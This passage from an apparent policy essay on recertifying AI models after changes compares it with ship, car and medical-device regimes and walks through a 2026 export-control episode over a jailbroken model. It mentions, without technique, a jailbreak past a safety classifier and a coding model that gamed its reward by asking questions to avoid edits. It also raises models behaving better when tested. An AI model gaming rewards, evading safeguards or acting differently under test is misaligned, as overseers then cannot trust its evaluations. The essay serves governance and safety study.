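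David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a very different account, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic mentions no such request in either of its statements.

The two sides disagreed, in effect, about a safety margin. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and it made this buffer larger for Fable than for any earlier model. It maintains that Amazon's researchers got into the buffer but did not reach the dangerous abilities behind it. No published standard existed for deciding whether Fable still had a margin, like a ship with freeboard to spare, or had lost it, as Sacks's account implied.

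Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The June version of the proposal had no numerical thresholds, and several of the companies drafting it sell the models it would be used to judge.

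### The repair and the test for return

Mythos returned first. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of organisations use it without a licence, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The main safeguard was presumably limiting licence-free use to those organisations.

Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable, aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports no change to the main model's weights, so a hash of the weights file would presumably be the same before and after the repair.

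A persistent attacker can still get past a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are not independent, however, and Anthropic also monitors for misuse. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. An assessor would still want to test the safeguard against repeated attempts as well as single requests.

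The classifier added in the repair also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that Fable's performance had deteriorated, though these complaints can't establish whether the classifier was responsible.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If they meant the old safeguards too, their view supports Anthropic's claim that the withdrawal was unnecessary as much as it supports the decision to end the withdrawal.

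Nobody has published a threshold that Fable had to meet. When Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also relied on promises from Anthropic, which agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Commerce can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Fable returned to service on July 1.

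The episode resembles the suspension of a ship's certificate until the owner repairs a defect, except that Anthropic received a letter without details of the fault, and outsiders still don't know what standard the repair met. A shipowner learns what to fix, and a surveyor can check the repair against a published requirement.

A scheme that reassessed models only after modifications would have missed the problem, since Fable had not changed between June 9 and June 12. The EU's Code of Practice would have handled it better, because it lists evidence that the original tests were unreliable as a reason to update a Model Report.

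### Objections, and the government's reply

Critics objected to the sudden loss of service as well as the missing standard. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, pointed out that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer systems. Some European lawmakers took the shutdown as proof that the US government could cut off their access at will.

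In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of proportionate remedies and a trusted process for evaluating models. For example, a milder order might have required Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model until it had fixed the classifier.

Others suspected the government's motives. Earlier in the year it had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. This doesn't prove retaliation, but without a published threshold, the government can't easily show that it would have treated another company the same way.

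The government's best argument is that it had to act quickly. Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people, and if the flaw was as serious as Sacks said, officials could not have waited months for a new regulation. Mayer Brown, despite its legal doubts, thought the models' reported abilities gave the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

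The need for speed doesn't explain why the rules remained secret afterwards. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### Licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress argues that several steps together amount to a licensing system, though none would alone. In one of these steps, on June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly, and it became public the next day.

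The argument has support on the right too. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, says its writer warned in early June that the order would in effect create involuntary licensing, and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Kessler came close to agreeing when he told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's procedure.

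The order disclaims licensing, and OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but refusing would have been a large risk just after its main competitor had lost two models. "Licensing in practice" therefore fairly describes the position of the largest developers. However, this arrangement lacks the parts of a licensing system that protect the applicant, such as published criteria, a decision deadline and a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

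### The framework since August

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, and the companies at a White House meeting agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish the text, so most of the industry does not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). A small developer may not know whether its next model is covered. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simple measure of computing or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

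*Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports, from accounts of a briefing for four large developers, that the framework excludes openly released models (Coleman, 2026). Outsiders can remove the safeguards on these models most easily. Conner noted that by October it was also unclear whether the framework allowed companies to share models with foreign governments. A ban on such sharing would affect Britain's institute, which had helped to test Fable.

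The June order has no provision for later changes to a reviewed model, and no public document shows whether the framework adds one. Anthropic has made two promises that cover some of these changes. It will give the government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and it will share the new safeguards it builds after a significant jailbreak so that officials can test them. Neither promise would cover an update that made a model more likely to help attackers, but no more capable, until somebody discovered the problem.

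## The cases compared: which changes should end a certificate

Regulators of ships, cars, medical devices and AI models have each had to decide when a change makes an earlier assessment unreliable. The table compares their rules, along with one company's policy and the export controls of June 2026.

| Regime | What prompts reassessment | Who decides | Approval before or after the change | What happens to the old certificate | How accumulated changes come to light |
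|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load line convention | An alteration that would require more freeboard | The Administration or a classification society | Before | It lapses automatically | Annual and renewal surveys; the calculation covers the whole ship |
| UN rules on vehicle software | An update that affects an approved characteristic | The carmaker, then the approval authority | Before | The authority extends or replaces it | The maker compares updates with the approval documents and keeps a register of versions |
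| FDA rules on medical devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved plan covers it | The maker, then the FDA | Before; a plan can cover future changes | It doesn't cover the changed device | The maker compares the device with the last version the FDA cleared |
| EU high-risk systems, from December 2027 | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | The provider, and an outside body for some products | Before | The law treats the result as a new system | No set method; CERRE suggests a periodic check |
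| EU general-purpose models | Another firm's modification that takes over a third of the original compute; under the Code of Practice, anything that undermines the developer's safety justification | The modifier or the developer | No approval | There is no certificate; the developer updates its Model Report | Six-monthly updates for the most capable models |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Release of a "substantially modified" frontier model | The developer | No approval; a public report by the time of release | There is no certificate | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
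| Anthropic's policy | Release of a significantly more capable model | Anthropic | No outside approval | The earlier analysis stays in use until the next report | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Export controls of June 2026 | New evidence about Fable 5's safeguards | The commerce secretary | After release, with no change to the model | Anthropic withdrew both models | No public provision |

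For ships, cars and medical devices, someone other than the maker can refuse a change under a written requirement. For general-purpose AI models, the developer usually decides whether a change matters, and customers can keep using the model either way. The export controls took two models out of use, but not under a published standard. No arrangement for general-purpose models combines a published limit with an automatic consequence, as the load line rule does.

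### Six changes and four tests

Suppose an assessor has certified a public chatbot built on the 100-billion-parameter model from the first section. The certificate sets three limits. On a ten-point scale, the chatbot's level may not exceed 4.0 in chemistry, where it starts at 3.0, or in hacking, where it starts at 3.5. Attackers may get dangerous help in at most 5% of attempts, and at first they succeed in 2%. Four different tests could decide when this certificate ends:

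- The compute test ends it if a change takes more than a third of the original training compute, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The distance test ends it if the model's levels in twelve abilities have moved by more than 0.5 in total from the certified baseline (the L1 distance). Testers measure the model without its tools and filters.
- The margin test ends it if the chatbot exceeds any of its three limits.
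- The plan test ends it after any change outside an agreed plan. The plan allows stricter filters and fine-tuning on ordinary customer conversations, as long as every version stays within the three limits.

The table applies these tests to six invented changes.

| Change | Compute | Distance | Margin | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 3 million tokens of harmful answers; attackers' success rises to 40% | Keep | Keep | End | End |
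| Quantisation; each of the twelve abilities falls by 0.05 | Keep | End | Keep | End |
| An urgent new filter after a jailbreak; attackers' success falls from 20% to 1% | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Continued training on 4 trillion tokens of legal texts; legal skills rise by 1.3 | End | End | Keep | End |
| A tool for running programs, with the same weights; hacking rises to 4.3 | Keep | Keep | End | End |
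| A year of weekly updates; each raises chemistry by 0.02 | Keep | End in week 26 | End in week 51 | End in week 51 |

The compute test gives the opposite answer to the margin test for four of the six changes. The harmful fine-tuning takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the threshold. If each weekly update takes 10²¹ FLOP, all 52 together take less than 3% of the threshold. Only the legal training uses enough compute to end the certificate, and it doesn't change the model's dangerous abilities.

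The distance test also disagrees with the margin test four times. It misses the harmful fine-tuning because the model has become more willing to help attackers without becoming more able, and it misses the new tool because testers measure the model alone. Quantisation makes the model slightly worse at everything, and the twelve small losses add up to 0.6. (A real quantised model might also refuse less reliably, so its developer would still have to repeat the attack tests.)

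The developer may add the filter under all four tests. But attackers were succeeding in 20% of attempts before the developer added it, so the chatbot had exceeded its limit although nobody had changed it. A certificate based on the safety margin should have ended when the jailbreak appeared, and the filter is the repair that allows the assessor to restore the certificate.

The plan test ends the certificate whenever the margin test does, and also after quantisation and the legal training, where a new assessment would find nothing wrong. But a developer can apply most of the plan test before starting work, by checking the proposed change against a list, whereas the margin test needs a finished model and a set of results. The two would work best together, with the plan test used to decide when a full assessment is due and the margin test used to decide whether the certificate remains valid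 after it. British rules for altered ships already separate these two decisions.

A better measure of distance might spare some harmless updates. A developer who trains a model on law wants its legal answers to change, so counting every changed answer would penalise successful training. *Where Did the Update Go?* proposes that developers declare, before training, where they expect decisions to change. An assessor then measures how often decisions change everywhere else. For the legal training, the developer would declare law, and the assessor would look for changes in chemistry and other subjects. The assessor would have to check each subject separately, because one edit in the paper's experiments looked local on average but completely rewrote the model's decisions for one group of cases.

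### The case for automatic lapse

A developer knows about its own update before anyone else does. If the certificate stays valid until an authority cancels it, the developer benefits from any delay. Automatic lapse would give the developer a reason to get the new version assessed quickly.

When a certificate lapses, customers and insurers also have a date on which certification ended. If a modified medical chatbot harms a patient, a court can use that date to establish how long the hospital's supplier had been offering an uncertified product.

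*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a rule of this kind. Under its "live certification", each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the model, and the changes that would be material. When a material change occurs, the certificate is automatically flagged or downgraded until an auditor has reviewed the change.

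As with ships, outsiders may not notice that a certificate has lapsed. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker of each company's recent audit conclusions, which an oversight body would update after material changes. If the tracker also listed certified versions, a hospital could look up its model as a vehicle inspector looks up software by its RxSWIN.

### Urgent safety fixes

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw should not have to wait for an assessor before fixing it. For example, if OpenAI had needed approval before editing the system prompt of the sycophantic GPT-4o, the wait would have prolonged the harm.

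Like the load line rule, an AI rule could exempt beneficial changes. It could let developers tighten a filter at once and submit test results within, say, a week. A developer that returns to the certified version needs no new approval, because the certificate still covers that version.

Draft guidance on another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, offers a way to separate such fixes from other updates. According to CERRE, the test is whether a software update introduces new or greater risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. Relevant factors include new routes for attackers, new kinds of attack, and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks. A filter that only blocks more requests would usually introduce no such risks.

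Retraining is harder to exempt. Dubiński and colleagues found that a repair may only hide misalignment from ordinary tests, and a developer might also describe a general upgrade as a safety fix. A short deadline for the test results would limit both problems, since an uncertified version would be in use for days instead of months.

### Splitting a change into small parts

If only large changes end a certificate, a developer can divide one large change into many small ones. In the weekly example, no update moves the model more than 0.02 from the previous version. Comparing every version with the certified baseline prevents this, and a renewal date catches whatever the comparison misses.

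The assessor also has to control when the baseline changes. Under Anthropic's policy, even a brief analysis can raise it. For a certificate, only a full assessment should set a new baseline, and the new baseline should not change the limits on dangerous abilities.

A company might also divide the work between several subsidiaries. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) respond to the same concern about spending thresholds by pointing out that company, labour and banking law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. This answer is less convincing for unrelated firms, which can together cross an EU compute threshold without any of them intending to avoid the rules.

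### Models that change every few hours

An assessment that takes weeks seems useless for a model that changes every day, and at least one commercial model changes more often than that. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, retrains its Composer model on customers' reactions. A course by the data science publisher Daily Dose of DS dates the announcement to March 2026.

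In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from customers' use of the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the new version on its own benchmark and others, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. Each cycle takes about five hours, so running continuously could produce about 1,750 versions between annual surveys.

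In tests on customers, Cursor found small but useful gains: Composer's edits stayed in their code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to exploit the rewards by asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Staff noticed through monitoring that it was making fewer edits, and changed the reward. The versions involved had presumably passed the tests before release, so testing alone was not enough to catch the problem.

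The assessor could certify Cursor's process and a set of limits, and leave the company to run automatic tests on every version. These tests need not take much compute. In an earlier example, detecting a fall in refusals from 98% to 97% took about 3,800 requests per version. At 500 tokens per answer, that is 1.9 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the billions that Cursor collects in each cycle. False alarms are a greater problem. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly fail about 88 versions a year, so the company would need a stricter threshold or a second test with fresh questions.

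If a new version fails and the developer never releases it, the previous version stays in service and should keep its certificate. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* notes that the FDA's guidance on change control plans recommends recording a failed modification and not implementing it.

Human testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards, so their work can't fit into a five-hour cycle. An assessor would have to schedule it separately and reserve it for larger changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends a similar division for robots and other machines controlled by AI. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while changes to core behaviour or exposure to hazards may require evaluating the system again.

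Assessors can also reuse much of their earlier work. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of a workflow often remain usable, but that claims about the model's answers need new evidence when the tested version changes materially. The paper accepts that frequent model changes sometimes make a proposed use impractical, but argues that old evidence still does not apply to the new model by default. A hospital might therefore stay on one certified version for six months while programmers get several new versions a day.

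Frequent updates also mean that customers may be using different versions at the same time. Developers often test an updated model on a random group of users and compare the results. CERRE finds it unclear whether EU law would treat such a trial as research or as deployment of a modified system. For a safety certificate, the trial should count as deployment, because its users face the same risks as anyone else.

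### Changes outside the weights

The Grok episode showed why a certificate should cover the whole configuration, not just the weights. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists the parts of a configuration as the weights, system prompts, sampling settings, retrieval, filters, caching and routing. A certificate could record a hash of each part that the assessor relied on, and the plan could specify which parts the developer may alter freely. Without such a plan, a routine change to caching could end the certificate.

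Some events undermine an assessment without altering the configuration, such as when someone publishes a new jailbreak or teenagers start using a service that the assessor tested with adults. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* distinguishes between changes in the service, in how people use it, and in the standard for judging its answers, because each can invalidate a different part of the assessment. A new group of users might require new tests with realistic questions from that group, while the tests of dangerous abilities remain valid.

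The load line convention makes defective fittings a ground for ending a certificate. An AI scheme would likewise need a ground for ending a certificate when safeguards no longer work, whatever the reason. That ground would have applied to Fable 5 in June 2026 if the government's view of the jailbreak was right. Applying it would have required somebody to state the limit that the model had exceeded.

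### The incentive not to look

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a law that applies only to models with dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose those properties. A certificate that ends when a test reveals a danger has the same flaw, since a developer can keep the certificate by testing less.

Under shipping rules, a ship's certificate stays valid only if its annual inspections are done. An AI certificate could likewise lapse when a required test is overdue. The developer would then gain nothing by avoiding the test. It might still choose a weak one, so the assessor should choose the questions and keep some of them secret.

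### Where the comparison with ships fails

Two competent naval architects will calculate the same freeboard for the same ship, so the convention can end a certificate before anyone has done the calculation. There is no formula for a model's safety margin, so assessors have to estimate it from a sample of questions, and two assessors may reach different results.

With weekly updates, the chatbot's true chemistry level passes 4.0 in week 51. If the updates continue and the test can be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, the measured level could first pass 4.0 anywhere from week 46 to week 56. A rule based on the true level would leave the chatbot's users unsure for ten weeks whether its certificate was valid.

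An AI rule should therefore depart from the convention's wording and tie lapse to events with a clear date, such as a measured result above the limit, an overdue test, or the release of a version outside the plan. The assessor could also set the limit for measured results at 3.9, so that a model with a true level above 4.0 doesn't pass because of an error of 0.1. This would sometimes end a certificate early, much as a generous assigned freeboard makes a ship safer but reduces the cargo it can carry.

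The limit of 4.0 is a weaker standard than a tabular freeboard. Governments have agreed on the freeboard tables, whereas Brundage and colleagues report that there is no consensus yet on how large a change in capability should trigger recertification. Unlike a hull, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

An AI assessor also has no single object to inspect, because a popular model runs as thousands of identical copies in many data centres, and anyone can download an openly released one. Type approval for cars is a closer match than a ship survey, because one approval covers every vehicle built to the same design. The assessor certifies a version of the model, and hashes or signed hardware reports show whether a particular copy matches it. Neither method helps with copies that people alter and run in private.

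Models are easier to regulate than ships in one respect, because automatic lapse is a milder penalty for the developer of a hosted model than for a shipowner, provided that the old version is still available and safe. The developer can keep the certified version and return to it, much as OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o. A yard that has cut away a superstructure can't put it back overnight, so losing the certificate may keep the ship out of service for months.

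### Safety cases that developers keep up to date

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that the developer define the scope of each case by describing the system and its safeguards, listing the assumptions and any expiry date, and saying which later changes the argument covers and which would require an updated case. After release, the developer would track measurements that support the argument. For example, if the case assumes that a safeguard stops a certain share of harmful requests, the developer would keep measuring that share. A new jailbreak or a set date could trigger an update.

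*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds a template for systems that keep changing. The template links performance indicators, which have alert thresholds, to the claims they support, and requires dated evidence traceable to earlier versions. One method is to argue that a new version is as safe as the one before. Used alone, that comparison would allow small losses of safety to accumulate across versions (bio-creep), so the developer would still need to compare new versions with the certified baseline.

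Of the four proposals, safety cases fit the margin test best because they record why the assessor accepted the model. Suppose the argument was that the chatbot could not carry out a cyberattack. Giving it a tool to run programs undermines that argument, even if its weights don't change. If the argument relied on filters instead, the tool might matter less.

The method is still immature. *Safety cases for frontier AI* expects early cases to rest mainly on a model's inability to cause serious harm, an argument that fails once the model becomes capable enough. When it was written, there were no well-established methods for supporting the alternatives, such as showing that safeguards would contain a dangerous model. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports suggest that this is still a problem in 2026, since METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Reviewers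 also have to judge each argument on its own merits, which makes their decisions less predictable than a freeboard calculation.

### Independent auditors

Brundage and colleagues would match how often something is checked to how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year. New training runs, releases and incidents would prompt separate reviews, and automatic monitoring would track the model's behaviour and settings continuously. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reached a similar view about risk models, the calculations that estimate how AI might cause harm. They did not agree on how often to update these models, but generally preferred updating them after substantive changes rather than only on a fixed schedule. A fixed schedule can be too slow when progress is rapid and wasteful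 when little is changing.

This proposal is the closest to the load line system and shares some of its weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best of current practice, and the two highest are not yet feasible. Only at the top level could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. At lower levels they depend more on what the company tells them, so an automatic downgrade may not happen if the company fails to report a change. Outsiders could detect some unreported changes by testing the model's outputs, but they could not judge how important those changes are.

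Auditors may also hesitate to deliver bad news to the companies that pay them, just as classification society surveyors were reluctant to delay commercial ships. Brundage and colleagues call for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, with progress by the end of 2026. They also propose a body that would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation.

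### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative law would largely avoid the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. It would apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into advanced general AI. Such a company might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models. Between reports, it would also disclose major decisions likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, regardless of whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

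They argue that training compute has become a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and programming, partly because it used more computing on each answer. Some risks also come from combining models. One model might be able to act independently but know nothing about biological weapons, while a weaker model at the same company has that knowledge. Separate certificates might not cover what the two can do together.

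Company-wide rules would suit Cursor's pace of updating better than a separate approval for each version. But somebody would still have to judge materiality by deciding which gain in capability is "substantial", and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measurement problems remain. Their approach also gives a hospital no way to tell whether it is using the version that was tested. And it leaves out small firms, including one that fine-tunes a downloaded model on harmful data for a few dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this gap for dangerous models behind the frontier and say they have no very good answer. A certificate for particular versions could therefore complement their proposal, mainly in hospitals and other places where a failure would be serious.

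### Certifying countries

A port officer accepts a foreign ship's certificate because the flag state is responsible for it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar basis for trust between governments. A new international organisation would certify countries, rather than firms or models, after checking that their laws met minimum standards and that they could enforce those laws. The proposal is partly modelled on the International Maritime Organization, which audits governments but has no power to punish them. Other states put pressure on countries that fail by refusing entry to their ships or detaining them.

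For AI, participating countries would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to them. A country might have to write these restrictions into its own law before it could be certified, which would strengthen the system. Each national regulator would license large models, the firms that train them and large data centres, and would require security measures against forbidden kinds of fine-tuning.

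Trager and colleagues leave the definition of a material change to national regulators, so their scheme would not settle any of the six cases above. It would help determine whether a hospital in one country can rely on an assessment made in another. Two regulators could apply the same limits but test less or more carefully, as the Coast Guard's inspectors found when they re-examined ships that ABS had passed.

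Enforcement would be harder than in shipping. A ship has to enter a port, where an officer can hold it. Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that export controls would have to develop further. A government can block a service that runs on a company's servers, as the United States did with Fable 5, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The scheme also needs the largest markets to take part. Trager and colleagues warn that the stronger version of the agreement could unravel if a few of them left.
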